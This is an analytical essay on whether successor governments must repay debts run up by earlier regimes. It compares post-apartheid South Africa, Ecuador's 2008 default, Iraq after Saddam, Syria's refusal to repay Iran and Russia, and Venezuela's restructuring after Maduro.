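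The last of four agreements with foreign creditors on the frozen debts took effect on 1 January 1994 and covered about $5 billion. According to Fin24's *Apartheid debt settled* (2001), South Africa paid 10 per cent in February and the rest in 15 half-yearly instalments. The outgoing government had thus committed its successor to most of the payments less than four months before the election.

The central bank had another liability that did not count as government debt. It had promised to deliver dollars at future dates, and these promises exceeded its dollar claims and reserves by $16 billion, more than ten times what the government owed abroad. Rustomjee thinks this shortfall put the bank at risk of default.

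Much of the domestic debt had built up since 1989, when it stood at only R79.9 billion and F.W. de Klerk, the last apartheid president, took office. The Helen Suzman Foundation's *Odious debt, hopeless theory* attributes the rise mainly to pensions, pay increases for public employees (especially teachers), and spending on the homelands, the territories to which the apartheid state assigned black South Africans. De Klerk had cut military spending heavily. In the last financial year before the election, the government used about a third of the R43 billion it raised to cover old foreign-exchange losses and shortfalls in official pension funds.

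### The campaign to cancel the debt

In *Apartheid Debt*, a paper from the Cape Town research group AIDC, campaigners urged the new government not to pay the apartheid-era debt. Njongonkulu Ndungane, the archbishop of Cape Town, joined them in April 1997, saying that the country's foreign and domestic debt should "be declared odious and written off". Probe International's *Paying for apartheid twice (excerpts only)* (2006) reproduces his speech and the main argument. The United Nations began describing apartheid as a crime against humanity in 1973, so banks that lent in the 1980s knew whom they were financing. On those facts, it was easy to argue that foreign loans met at least two of Sack's conditions, the people's lack of consent and the lenders' knowledge.

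According to the *TRC Final Report*, another group, the Apartheid Debt Co-ordinating Committee, suggested to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that creditors could cancel their loans as an admission of complicity. The commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, asked for a careful study of the costs and benefits instead of endorsing cancellation. It saw a strong argument for consulting other countries with similar debts.

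People who argued about "the apartheid debt" often meant different things. *Unforgivable* (1999), Probe International's repost of an *Economist* article, gives the figures from the finance ministry and from Jubilee 2000, an international campaign for debt cancellation.

| Amount | What it covers | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| R250 billion | "Apartheid debt" in 1994 | Apartheid Debt Co-ordinating Committee |
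| R192.1 billion | Government debt in March 1994 | Reserve Bank |
| R86.7 billion | "Apartheid debt" in 1993, with some liabilities that governments do not normally count | Jubilee 2000's South African branch |
| £11 billion | Foreign debt in 1994 | World Bank |
| R240 million | Foreign debt from the apartheid era still unpaid in 1999 | Finance ministry |

The largest figure is about a thousand times the smallest. The World Bank's figure is far above the R4 billion that the central government owed abroad, probably because it includes the debts of companies and state enterprises.

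The debt was a serious burden, as the campaigners argued. By 1998 the government was paying R40 billion a year in interest, about as much as it spent on education and twice what the committee said it spent on health. But 40 per cent of the debt was owed to a public body that invested civil servants' pension contributions. Until 1990 the state paid pensions largely out of current contributions. It then began to build up a fund, which lent much of its money back to the government by buying bonds. *Hard to wipe SA's slate clean* (Eveleth, 1998) reports campaigners' argument that taxpayers owed this part of the debt to themselves, and that returning to the old system could free R8 to R10 billion.

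Lesetja Kganyago, who managed the debt at the finance department, replied that the money belonged to the employees and that the fund was already 30 per cent short of what it would need if they all retired. Walker and Nattrass (2002), in *'Don't owe, won't pay!'*, accept that the contributions may have been too high but do not think the case is clear. The dispute was about how to fund pensions, and a state under any regime can change how it funds them without declaring a debt odious.

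### Why the ANC paid

Treasury officials wrote to Pahnecke in 2018 that the ANC had honoured the inherited debt to show that South Africa was a credible borrower (*Sovereign borrowing without odiousness*, doctoral thesis, 2023). Mandela had begun to signal this as soon as he took office by keeping the old government's finance minister and central bank governor. Within six months, the rating agency Moody's rated the country's debt as investment grade. In December 1994, the government sold $750 million of bonds to foreign investors at 1.93 percentage points above the US government's borrowing rate.

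Foreign lenders had worked for years to secure repayment. Barclays, a British bank with £766 million frozen in South Africa, first met ANC leaders in 1985. A London newspaper story reprinted in Papers Past (1987) said the bank hoped to persuade a future ANC government to honour the debt, but a Barclays spokesman said the meetings were only a way of making contact.

Mandela's government did not want to borrow much abroad. In its first budget, it planned to raise only about $500 million there, 4.9 per cent of its total borrowing. Credit at home mattered more, because the government had to sell tens of billions of rands' worth of bonds to South African investors every year. Default would also have taken money from many of its own supporters. Private insurers held 21 per cent of the debt by 1998, Kganyago said, and trade union provident funds held bonds too.

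The *Economist* writer and the Helen Suzman Foundation both predicted that default would make new borrowing more expensive, and the foundation thought even serious talk of cancellation would. South Africa did not default, so the predictions about default were not tested. Some campaigners suspected the government had another motive for not defaulting. A founder of the Jubilee movement wrote in Probe International's *Apartheid South Africa as a case study for cancellation of illegitimate debt* (2003) that the government's reluctance had much to do with its turn towards free-market policies. The founder added that the debt campaign had been partly a way to fight those policies.

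South Africa took a different line as a creditor. According to *Saddled with apartheid debts* (Musume, 1997), it cancelled the debts of Namibia, which it had ruled until 1990, because it considered them odious. The two decisions can be reconciled, because a lender that forgives a debt gives up its own money, while a borrower that repudiates one takes someone else's and may face consequences later. Walker and Nattrass draw the same distinction when they argue that voluntary cancellation by foreign banks would have been much safer for South Africa than repudiation.

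The campaign's claims for neighbouring countries raise a further difficulty. Probe International counts £17 billion that Angola, Mozambique and others borrowed because South African attacks and blockades had damaged their economies. These were often cheap loans from governments and the World Bank, and they helped people to survive, so they do not fit Sack's doctrine well. Mozambique would have a better complaint against South Africa for causing the damage, but that complaint assumes that South Africa is still the same state. If an ANC government had avoided repaying the banks by arguing that the country was new, it could have used the same argument against Mozambique.

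### Whether the voters of 1994 were the people who had borrowed

The law treated South Africa as one continuous state. The old parliament passed the interim constitution of 1993, under which the Republic remained bound by its treaties. Megliani describes an older theory that a state stays the same because its population continues, whatever happens to its institutions. South Africa's population was the same before and after the election, although the electorate had grown about ninefold.

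Black South Africans could have claimed that, like a colonised people, they had not been part of the state that borrowed the money. Apartheid law had denied them the vote, and from 1976 it stripped millions of them of citizenship by declaring four homelands independent. But the ANC had always insisted that they were South Africans, and no other country recognised the homelands as states. Arguing in 1994 that the majority had never belonged to the South African state would have meant accepting what the apartheid government had said about them.

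The new government also took over the homelands' debts. Banks had lent to the homelands through facilities meant only for short-term needs. In late 1993 Standard Bank demanded R60 million from the Lebowa homeland, according to Probe International's *Should we pay debt past regime* (1997). If the homelands had never been real states, their debts were easier to treat as South Africa's own.

The majority's better argument was that they belonged to the state but had never authorised those who acted for it. Madison's idea of tacit assent does not refute this argument, since many had protested at great risk. Taft's test in the Tinoco case does not fit well either, because it required the people's acquiescence, and by the mid-1980s the government was ruling under a state of emergency.

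This is a strong argument against the loans that foreign banks made in the 1980s, but by 1994 the central government had little of that debt left to refuse to repay. The argument is weaker against the domestic debt. Insurance companies had bought government bonds partly because the law required it, so it is hard to say, as Sack would, that they had committed a hostile act against the nation. A good part of the borrowing after 1989 had also paid teachers and pensioners. John Kane-Berman, who ran a South African research institute, argued in Probe International's *Institute against writing off apartheid debt* (1999) that spending through segregated institutions was not odious for that reason alone, because "what counts is what it was spent on."

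The argument also became harder to use over time. Walker and Nattrass point out that by 2002 most of the debt dated from after apartheid, and that investors could trade most of it, so many holders had never lent to the old regime. Some of the new debt had replaced the old, which weakens their point about dates. The treasury officials told Pahnecke that the government had been "borrowing debt to pay back debt" since 1994, though an elected government signed for each new loan.

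### Ecuador's audit and default

Rafael Correa, a left-wing economist, became president of Ecuador in January 2007 after winning an ordinary election. That July he set up a commission to audit the country's borrowing since 1976. Its members included officials and debt campaigners, among them Éric Toussaint. The commission published its findings in November 2008. It traced Ecuador's main foreign bonds back through three decades of refinancing:

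- In the 1970s, military governments borrowed heavily from foreign banks.
- From 1983, an elected government took over the dollar debts of private companies, which could repay it in local currency on easy terms.
- In 1992, officials gave up the right to argue that the time limit for suing over old bank loans had expired.
- In 1995, the government exchanged the bank loans for bonds.
- In 2000, after defaulting on those bonds, it replaced them with new ones due in 2012 and 2030.

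The commission concluded that the bonds were illegitimate and that officials had broken Ecuadorian law, for example by failing to get required approvals. The 2012 bonds totalled $510 million and paid 12 per cent interest, while the 2030 bonds totalled $2.7 billion and paid 10 per cent.

In November 2008 Ecuador withheld an interest payment of $30.6 million on the 2012 bonds, and on 12 December Correa announced that it would not pay. It stopped paying on the 2030 bonds a few months later. The country could still afford the payments, even though the price of oil, its main export, had collapsed. It had several billion dollars in reserves, and its public debt was only about a quarter of annual output. It also kept paying a third set of bonds, due in 2015.

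In the spring of 2009, Correa's government offered to buy back the two sets of bonds without asking a court to rule on the commission's findings. Holders of about 91 per cent of the bonds accepted 35 cents on the dollar, so Ecuador retired about $2.9 billion of debt for about $1 billion. The low price is poor evidence that investors accepted the commission's case, because they were selling to the borrower whose refusal to pay had driven the price down, and their alternative was years of litigation.

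Over the next few years Ecuador borrowed mainly from Chinese state banks and companies, often against future oil sales. It returned to the bond market in June 2014, when it sold $2 billion of ten-year bonds at 7.95 per cent. That was less than the 10.75 per cent it had paid in 2005, but interest rates had fallen everywhere. Its premium over American government bonds had fallen only from about 6 percentage points to a little over 5. Bolivia, a poorer country, had sold ten-year bonds at 4.875 per cent in 2012.

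Even so, the default probably saved money at first. If it added 2 percentage points to the rate on the 2014 bonds, it cost $40 million a year, while interest on the bonds that Ecuador bought back had been about $300 million a year. This comparison leaves out the cost of the Chinese loans and of five years without access to the bond market. No one can separate the effect of the 2008 default from that of the 1999 default, which had already damaged Ecuador's reputation as a borrower.

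### A flaw in the loan or a change of regime

South Africa had a much stronger claim than Ecuador to be a new political community, yet it paid the debt it inherited. Ecuador had adopted a new constitution two months before its default, which might also make it a new state by Aristotle's criterion. But the people who approved that constitution had been voting in national elections since 1979, and Correa based his case against the debt on how officials had contracted it.

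The two governments' different choices depended more on who would bear the loss. South African savers and pensioners held most of South Africa's debt, and the government needed to keep borrowing from them. Foreign investors held most of the bonds Ecuador refused to pay, and Ecuador had oil to offer other lenders.

Pahnecke argues that the law should ignore the type of regime. He considers the odious debt doctrine redundant because ordinary contract law and human rights law already let a state refuse to repay an unjustified loan, whether a dictatorship or a democracy borrowed the money. Under contract law, for example, a state can argue that the official had no authority to sign, or that the terms were unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court should not enforce them.

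This approach has several advantages. Before paying out a loan, a lender can check whether parliament has approved it, but it cannot know whether a revolution will come. A judge can also examine one contract, as Mozambique's Constitutional Council did, without deciding whether the whole government was legitimate, and the other loans stay in force.

A rule about flaws would have helped the ANC very little, though, because the apartheid parliament could authorise its loans legally. The constitution itself denied most South Africans a vote for that parliament, a wrong that would not appear in the loan contract. Human rights law might be used against a loan that paid directly for repression. It would be harder to use against a loan for a power station, even if that loan freed other money for the army, as Probe International says such loans did.

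A different weakness in Ecuador's case is the country's own later conduct. The commission's complaints went back to the 1970s, but in the exchange of 2000 creditors gave up about 40 per cent of what Ecuador owed them, and the country then paid interest on the new bonds for eight years. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that learns of a fraud or a bribe and carries on as if the treaty were valid may lose the right to object. The convention does not govern bonds, but the same principle seems fair to investors who bought them in the meantime. It would not excuse defects that officials had hidden, and an independent court would have been better placed than Correa's own commission to identify them.

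Even under a rule about flaws, a change of regime may matter because it can excuse a delay in objecting. A dictator who took a bribe to sign a loan will not complain about it while in office, and the people who would complain cannot go to court. So it makes sense to count the time for objecting from the day a government free to object takes office. For South Africa, that day came in 1994. For the loans Ecuador's military rulers signed, it came in 1979, almost thirty years before Correa refused to pay.

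## Iraq, Syria and Venezuela: debts after a ruler is removed

South Africa and Ecuador changed their governments by election. American forces removed the rulers of Iraq in 2003 and Venezuela in 2026, and rebels drove out Syria's ruler in 2024. Iraq's creditors cancelled most of their claims after the United States pressed them to. Syria's new government calls the country's debts to Iran and Russia odious and refuses to pay them. In Venezuela, the ousted president's deputy took over and is now asking creditors for relief on debts that her own political movement incurred.

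### Iraq's 80 per cent reduction

When Saddam Hussein's government collapsed in 2003, Iraq owed about $160 billion, or 573 per cent of its annual output, according to The National's *Trump complicates Syria’s debt restructuring challenges*. Saddam had borrowed much of the money in the 1980s for his war against Iran.

The American government argued that Iraqis should not have to repay Saddam Hussein's debts because he had not borrowed the money on their behalf or for their benefit. Raghunath (2003), in *Can The “Odious Debt” Incurred By Leaders Like Saddam Be Forgiven?*, compared the debts to charges on a stolen credit card, whose owner neither agreed to the thief's purchases nor gained from them. But a thief never has authority to use the card, whereas other states had dealt with Saddam's government as Iraq's for more than twenty years. American case law was also against the argument, as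 the leading US ruling, quoted by Raghunath, holds that "though the government changes, the nation remains".

The rule against war debts would not have helped Iraq much either, because Saddam had borrowed mainly to fight Iran, which did not go on to govern Iraq.

On 21 November 2004, the Paris Club of creditor governments agreed to cancel 80 per cent of the $38.9 billion that Iraq owed its members. The United States had wanted to cancel about 95 per cent, while France had proposed 50 per cent. The members would cancel 30 per cent at once, another 30 per cent when the IMF approved an economic programme for Iraq, and the last 20 per cent after Iraq had completed three years under it. Iraq would repay the remaining $7.8 billion over 23 years.

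Iraq then asked its commercial creditors to accept a similar loss. In 2005 and 2006 it offered holders of small claims 10.25 cents in cash for each dollar owed. Large creditors could exchange each dollar for new bonds with a face value of 20 cents, which paid 5.8 per cent interest and would mature in 2028. Anyone who sold those bonds straight away got much less than 20 cents, because investors wanted a higher rate for lending to Iraq. A creditor that rejected the offer and won in court would have had little to collect, because in May 2003 the UN Security Council had barred creditors from seizing Iraq's oil revenue.

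Under these agreements, the debts were valid but Iraq could not afford to pay them. If Saddam's loans had never bound Iraq, it would have owed nothing on them, and the IMF's view of its economic policy would have been irrelevant. The Paris Club also cancelled the same share of every loan, whether the money had bought weapons or power equipment.

Both sides had reasons to keep the word "odious" out of the agreements. A creditor government that accepted the term would have come close to admitting that it had knowingly financed a tyrant, and other debtors would have claimed that their debts were odious too. Raghunath cites an estimate by Jubilee 2000 that past dictators of 25 countries had borrowed about $500 billion, almost a quarter of the developing world's debt. He adds that poor countries avoid even hinting that they accept the doctrine, because lenders might then expect them to default.

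Iraq probably also had a more practical reason not to use Sack's doctrine. It would have had to prove what each creditor knew about each loan, and it would have lost some of those arguments. An 80 per cent cut to all the debts required no such proof. Pénet may still be right that the idea of odious debt helped Iraq, since creditors who feared an argument about Saddam's loans had one more reason to settle.

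### What Assad's government owed

Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia in December 2024, after more than thirteen years of uprising and civil war. Iran and Russia had supported him with money, goods and soldiers, and it is hard to establish how much of this help was a loan.

Russia's share of the debt seems fairly small. Al Majalla's *Syria’s new rulers to audit Iran loan spending for illegalities* mentions a 2014 loan of less than $1 billion for state employees' pay and another of $700 million in 2017. *Syria in Figures* (2025), by the consultancy Karam Shaar Advisory, adds $1 billion in export loans from late 2020. The Jerusalem Post's *Syria refuses to pay back Assad-era debts to Russia, Iran* cites a World Bank figure of about $1.2 billion still outstanding, with no missed payments.

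Estimates that include Iran vary much more. The table lists those reported in these publications and The National, including figures from Reuters, the World Bank and the Peterson Institute, an American economic research centre.

| Amount | What it covers | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| $4.5 billion | Limit of Iran's credit line, as of 2019 | Reuters |
| $7.6 billion | Four Iranian loans, 2013 to 2017 | Al Majalla |
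| Almost $17 billion | Overdue payments to Iran at the end of 2024 | World Bank, from Syrian central bank data |
| $30 billion | Iran and Russia together | Syria's interim foreign minister |
| $30 to $50 billion | Iran and Russia together | Peterson Institute |
| $50 billion | Iran alone | Leaked Iranian foreign ministry documents |

The lower figures cover recorded credit. Assad had lost his best oilfields, so Syria bought Iranian oil on credit, along with food and other imports. Al Majalla values the oil shipments from 2013 to 2018 at $10.3 billion and reports that the Syrian authorities did not pay for them. Unpaid oil could explain why the central bank's figure is so much higher than the four loans.

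The higher figures probably include military support that neither government disclosed. Iran funded Syrian militias and brought in foreign ones, such as the Fatimyoun and Zaynabyoun brigades, while Russia funded a Syrian army unit called the Fifth Corps. Karam Shaar Advisory reasons that if at most $7.6 billion of the $50 billion Iran claims is verifiable civilian debt, most of the rest is likely undisclosed military support. Using the World Bank's figure, the unexplained part would fall from about $42 billion to $33 billion.

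That inference is reasonable, but the $50 billion figure may also be wrong. According to al-Issa in *Odious debt*, Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Ismail Baghaei called it "truly exaggerated" in December 2024 but didn't give another number.

Money that a government spends on its own militia in another country is a debt only if that country agreed to repay it. Al-Issa cites an analysis in which part of Iran's contribution came from its own military budget, under the heading of "forward defense". She also quotes the economist Karam Shaar, who says the Syrian parliament approved only a negligible part of the debts, relating to some credit lines. Syria could therefore contest much of a $50 billion claim by asking Iran for the signed loan agreements, without discussing what kind of ruler Assad was.

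Iran had already tried to recover some of the money through investments. The Jerusalem Post describes one proposal under which Iran would have invested $125 million in a phosphate mine in return for a share of its output for 50 years. Few such plans succeeded. Iranian companies also failed to win either a mobile phone licence or the container terminal at Latakia.

### Iran's demand and Syria's counterclaim

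Nine days after Assad's government fell, Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei announced that Syria's new rulers would have to take on its debts to Iran. He mistakenly relied on the principle of "succession of states", which applies when one state replaces another. Only Syria's government had changed, and the rule that a state keeps its obligations after a change of government gives Iran a stronger claim than state succession would.

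Within a week, the Lebanese newspaper Al-Modon reported that the new administration was preparing to demand $300 billion in compensation from Iran. Al-Issa notes that the report relied on an unnamed source and that no official had confirmed it. Karam Shaar Advisory, however, treats the demand as already made.

A counterclaim on this scale would be six times Iran's largest reported claim, and it would raise a problem of continuity. Most of the damage happened while Assad governed, so Syria can claim for it only if it is still the same state. In that case, Assad's acts in office were also Syria's acts, including his invitation to Iranian forces. A state that asks for another's military help cannot usually complain later that the help was an unlawful intervention. Syria could answer that Assad had no right to consent on its behalf, or that no government's consent can excuse attacks on civilians.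 The second answer is better because it does not cast doubt on every other agreement Assad made.

The dispute sharpened on 2 December 2026, when Syria's finance minister, Mohammed Yisr Barnieh, told parliament that the debts to Iran and Russia were "odious" and that Syria would not pay either country a single dollar or Syrian pound. He added that the matter was a political one for the foreign ministry and that Syria had its own financial claims against both countries, according to the Egyptian news site فيتو's *وزير المالية السوري يرفض سداد ديون بلاده في عهد الأسد لروسيا* (2026).

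Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied the next day that the debts "remain outstanding until paid", in the words of Press TV's *Syria's debts to Iran 'remain outstanding until paid'* (2026). On 7 December Baghaei made the case for continuity correctly, telling reporters that Syria is still Syria, whoever governs it and however they came to power. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *叙利亚新政权打算不还旧政府欠款，伊朗回应* (2026), also includes his claim that the money had helped the Syrian people in their hardest years.

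Syria's foreign ministry responded that evening with a milder statement than Barnieh's. *Syria refuses to burden its people with consequences of Iran’s military intervention* (Eyon, 2026), a state news agency report, quotes Mohammad al-Jaffal, an adviser at the ministry. He rejected any obligation to pay for Iran's military intervention but said that Syria would examine Iranian claims without first recognising them as valid. He said that state continuity does not automatically make every debt of the old government legitimate, and that anyone who claims money must establish the legal basis for it, how the government used it and who benefited.

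So Syria accepts that it is the same state and disputes the loans themselves. This avoids the weakness in Chicherin's claim at Genoa that a revolution cancels obligations in general.

### How an audit would work

Auditing the debts would be a middle course between paying and refusing. Al Majalla reports that analysts have suggested Syria suspend Iran's demands until it has an elected government and has examined all its public debt. The auditors would look for borrowed money spent against the interests of the Syrian people. Syria could refuse to repay that money unless the creditor proved that it had not known how the government would use it.

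Under Sack's doctrine, the state that refuses to pay has to prove its case, but both this proposal and al-Jaffal's statement put the burden of proof on the creditor. That seems fair for the unpublished military support, since Iran, which says it lent the money, should have the contracts. It is harder to justify for oil that plainly arrived, because Iran can show what it delivered but the Syrian government holds the records of who used it.

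Iran's knowledge would be easy to prove, because its forces took part in Assad's campaigns. The auditors would struggle most with money that served several purposes. Iranian credit supported the Syrian currency and paid for oil used by both bakeries and tanks. From 2018 Assad's government hid defence and presidential spending in the budget for debt repayment, so the published accounts may not help much.

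### Why "war debt" is the stronger ground

*What will happen to Syria’s war debts after decades as a pariah?*, a Reuters column published in Business Day in May 2025, argues that Syria is unlikely to win by calling the debts odious, because scholars cannot agree on what the word covers. But it adds that most people would agree that war debts should not bind the winners.

Syria would have less to prove on this ground, because it would need to show when and why Assad borrowed, but not that Syrians had withheld their consent or gained nothing. The Athenian democrats did repay a loan of this kind in 403 BC, but they did so to make peace with their fellow citizens, and paying Iran would not obviously reconcile Syrians with each other.

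The column cites Mexico's refusal to pay Maximilian's debts and Britain's treatment of the Boer republics. It also cites Cambodia's more recent refusal to repay what Lon Nol's American-backed government borrowed from the United States in 1974 and 1975, while it was losing a civil war to the Khmer Rouge. The Cambodian precedent is weaker than it looks, because the loans paid for food and other farm goods and the United States went on asking for repayment for decades. The case shows that a government can refuse such a debt, but not that creditors accept a rule against collecting it.

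Cambodia's food loans also show how broadly "war debt" might be defined. A government that buys rice on credit can spend more of its own money on shells. If that makes the loan a war debt, then so is anything a government borrows during a civil war, including money for flour in a besieged city. Under a narrower rule that covered only loans for weapons, soldiers and similar purposes, Syria would still owe for part of the Iranian oil.

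The column leaves open how to treat loans made before the war that fell due during it. A creditor who agrees to wait provides no new money, but the government can spend what it would have repaid. If the war-debt rule also covered these loans, creditors who waited would lose their claims, and others would demand repayment as soon as fighting broke out.

This affects Russia more than Iran. Syria once owed almost $10 billion to the Soviet Union, a claim that Russia inherited. Russia forgave much of it in 2005, but according to Karam Shaar Advisory, it was still Syria's main foreign creditor when the uprising began in 2011. Barnieh's refusal covers everything Syria owes Russia, but the war cannot justify refusing to pay any pre-war debt that remains.

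### Refusing some creditors and paying others

Barnieh put Syria's public debt, excluding what it owes Iran and Russia, at about $4.9 billion, or 10 per cent of annual output. He also told parliament that Syria was close to a settlement with the Islamic Development Bank, which lends to Muslim countries. Syria would repay 20 per cent of what it owes the bank, and the other 80 per cent would become a 15-year interest-free loan. Assad's government failed to pay this debt too, but Syria can hope to borrow from the bank again.

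凤凰网 reports that the World Bank puts Syria's total foreign debt at $22.3 billion. On those figures, refusing to repay Iran and Russia would remove about four-fifths of it. The Paris Club cancelled much the same share for Iraq, but with the creditors' agreement, which Syria's creditors have not given.

Iran has few ways to make Syria pay. Karam Shaar Advisory points out that there is no international mechanism for collecting the money, and that Iran lacks the diplomatic and economic influence that creditors have used after other regimes fell. Haiti, for example, tried to avoid debts from the Duvalier dictatorship but paid some under threat of Western sanctions, according to al-Issa.

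Syria may find Russia a harder creditor to refuse. Adnan Mazarei, who wrote the Peterson Institute's report, told The National in early 2025 that warmer relations between the United States and Russia made it less certain that Washington would support a Syrian claim of odious debt.

### Venezuela's debts and creditors

American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Much of the governing group stayed in office. Kargman writes in *Venezuela 2.0* that many people still see the political system as lacking legitimacy because it sidelined the opposition, which had overwhelmingly won the 2024 presidential election.

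Venezuela had stopped paying most of its foreign debts in 2017 and had published no debt figures for about a decade. In January analysts put the total at $150 to $170 billion, according to *Venezuela debt rally belies complex creditor web, political quagmire*, a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. On 24 November the government gave its own figure of $237.5 billion for the end of 2025, according to La República's *Venezuela calcula deuda total en US$237.500 millones en medio de reestructuración* (2026). That was about 242 per cent of annual output. The breakdown below comes from Infobae's *Venezuela busca un acuerdo con sus acreedores para reestructurar su deuda externa* (2026), with some amounts calculated from its percentages.

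| Type of debt | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial debt, mostly bonds | $116.5 billion | 49.1% |
| Non-financial debts of PDVSA, the state oil company | $67.3 billion | 28.3% |
| Arbitration awards and claims | About $26 billion | 11.1% |
| Loans from other governments | About $23 billion | 9.8% |
| Loans from international institutions | About $4 billion | 1.8% |

PDVSA's non-financial debts, which include unpaid supplier bills and pensions, account for much of the difference between the estimates. Without them, the official total would be about $170 billion. Bonds make up roughly $110 billion of the debt, including about $46 billion in unpaid interest, according to EconoTimes' *Venezuela Plans Debt Restructuring as Burden Reaches $237.5 Billion* (2026).

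China is Venezuela's largest government creditor. Estimates of its claims range from about $10 billion to roughly $20 billion, the figure in the Atlantic Council's *Inside the power struggle over Venezuela’s debt restructuring*. Much of this comes from loans that Venezuela was repaying in oil. ConocoPhillips, Exxon Mobil and other companies claim about $16 billion for property that Venezuela seized, mostly under Maduro's predecessor, Hugo Chávez. The main bondholders' committee includes large American investment firms such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price. Its members held $22 billion of the debt by October, according to La República's *El bloque de acreedores de Venezuela crece hasta alcanzar los US$22.000 millones* (2026).

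The opposition challenged some of these bonds while Maduro was still in power. In May 2017 the asset-management arm of Goldman Sachs bought PDVSA bonds with a face value of $2.8 billion for about 31 cents on the dollar. Critics called them "hunger bonds" because the sale gave Maduro's government cash while Venezuelans were short of food. Julio Borges, the opposition politician who led the National Assembly, said he would advise any future democratic government not to pay them.

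The opposition also challenged another set of PDVSA bonds in court in New York. These fell due in 2020 and gave their holders a claim on just over half the shares in the parent company of Citgo, PDVSA's American refining business. The opposition's lawyers argued that the bonds were invalid because the constitution required the National Assembly to approve them and it never had. A federal judge upheld the bonds in 2020. An appeals court then sent the case back to be decided under Venezuelan law, and the judge upheld them again in September 2025.

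Borges objected to what the money would do for Maduro, which is close to Sack's doctrine. The case about the 2020 bonds instead concerned officials' authority, as in Mozambique, and the argument would have made sense even if Maduro had governed democratically.

### Relief for the government that borrowed

On 1 December 2026 Rodríguez told parliament that she wanted a "friendly" agreement with creditors and would not sell off the country's assets to pay them. The government plans a single restructuring for the state and PDVSA but has not announced how much relief it wants. Rodríguez expects an agreement to make possible between $10 billion and $17 billion in new loans. She said the government had hired a firm three months earlier to audit the debt, and that she would not accept commercial debts caused by corruption.

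Frank Muci, a policy fellow at the London School of Economics, had described a problem with such a deal in February, in OMFIF's *Bondholders should be less excited about Venezuelan debt restructuring*. Chávez and Maduro ran up most of the debt before 2017, and the money went into a corrupt system for allocating foreign currency and into wasteful spending. Cancelling most of it for a new democratic government would be easy to defend, but he wrote that doing so for the regime that borrowed the money is "sort of incoherent", even if it is in Venezuela's national interest.

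The argument for debt relief after a dictatorship relies on a difference between those who borrowed and those who must repay. This difference partly exists in Venezuela, where ordinary people had no more control over Maduro's loans than Iraqis had over Saddam's. But relief would also give more money to officials from the group that misused the original loans. Creditors of a new government can at least hope that it will spend better than the old one, whereas Rodríguez would be asking them to excuse her own side's mistakes.

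Her plan to refuse corrupt debts has a similar weakness. An honest audit might well find bribes, but creditors will ask why Venezuela did not object sooner. She can hardly blame the delay on Maduro, as a new government could, because she was his vice-president. An auditor she hired will also have to show that it can investigate her colleagues.

Venezuela cannot pay in full whoever governs it, so it has a case for relief that needs no change of regime and survives Muci's objection. Its finance ministry expected net oil and gas income of $12.8 billion in 2026, according to La República. Interest of 5 per cent on $237.5 billion would use up nearly all of that, at $11.9 billion a year. The country also faces rebuilding costs of around $37 billion after two earthquakes on 24 June. Muci himself thought that a restructuring under Rodríguez might not be terrible for Venezuela if good advisers ran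 it, and that the country might never get a better chance, since a later American president could have other priorities.

Whether Rodríguez's government can make a lasting deal is a separate issue. Gustavo García, an economist who works with the opposition leader María Corina Machado, argues that a government without "original legitimacy" cannot restructure the debt. He said a Machado government would audit the foreign debt to see whether officials had issued it lawfully. García's principle is too strong, because under it few military governments could have settled a debt. Under Taft's test in the Tinoco case, a government could bind Costa Rica if it was in control and the people acquiesced. Rodríguez's government can fairly claim to be in control, although the United States controls most of the country's oil revenue. Acquiescence is harder to show after an election that the opposition won.

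Creditors therefore have some reason to worry about an early deal. If they exchange old bonds for new ones now, a later government might question both. Kargman adds in *Restructuring Venezuela's Sovereign Debt and Rebuilding Its Economy Post-Maduro* that without a government people regard as legitimate, Venezuela will find it hard to build support at home for reform or attract the foreign help it needs to recover.

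### What decided each case

Legal doctrine has had the least influence in Venezuela, where the government is relying mainly on its inability to pay. In Iraq, it gave the United States a moral argument, but the final terms came from bargaining. It matters more in Syria, where it helps explain which creditors the government is refusing to pay. But the Syrian government has not asked a court or arbitrator to decide, and its refusal has had few consequences so far because Iran is in a weak position.

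Inability to pay explains why Iraq and Venezuela needed large debt reductions, but it explains Syria's refusal less well. If Barnieh's estimate of $48 billion for annual output is right, the overdue payments to Iran come to about 35 per cent of output, a much lighter burden than Iraq's or Venezuela's. Early in 2025 the World Bank put Syria's output at only $17.5 billion, which would raise that share to 97 per cent. Syria also faces rebuilding costs of perhaps $250 billion, and almost half its people are poor. It could make a case for relief on these grounds, but its ministers have argued mainly about what the money paid for.

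American support was decisive in securing Iraq's 80 per cent debt cut. Iraq's inability to pay cannot by itself explain a cut of that size, because France assessed the same economy and proposed 50 per cent. Raghunath predicted in 2003 that a poor country without a supporter like the United States would be in default if it called its debts unenforceable.

The United States has even more power over Venezuela's debt, but how it will use that power is less clear. President Trump has signed an order that keeps creditors from seizing Venezuelan oil revenue. OMFIF reports that in January he told ConocoPhillips and Exxon Mobil they should write off their old claims if they would not invest. Muci reasoned that Trump wanted money for new oil production, which would take about $100 billion over a decade, and saw creditors as an obstacle. But American funds hold many of the bonds. The price of some rose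 from about 6 cents on the dollar in 2020 to around 40 after Maduro's capture, so some investors evidently expect to profit.

China's position limits what Washington can impose. The Atlantic Council points out that China could reject the terms or disrupt other countries' debt negotiations. The IMF, which would normally judge how much a country can afford to pay, is not involved in the restructuring for now. Without its assessment, creditors who think they are losing too much will find it easier to claim that the United States is favouring its own investors.

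## What makes a collective with changing members the same agent

Syria's foreign ministry accepts that Syria is still the state Assad ruled, while Chicherin claimed at Genoa that a revolution gives a country a new legal status. To judge such claims, we need a rule for when an organised body is still the same body after its members, rulers or laws change. Philosophers and lawyers have variously tied a collective's identity to its members, its constitution, its people, its succession of representatives, or its way of reaching judgments.

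A quarrel among the Greek commanders in 480 BC shows how much these answers can differ. The Persians had sacked Athens, and the surviving Athenians had fled to the island of Salamis. When the Athenian commander Themistocles tried to speak, the Corinthian Adeimantus told him to find a state first. Themistocles answered that the Athenians had a city as long as they had two hundred ships ready for action, and he threatened to sail to Italy and settle there.

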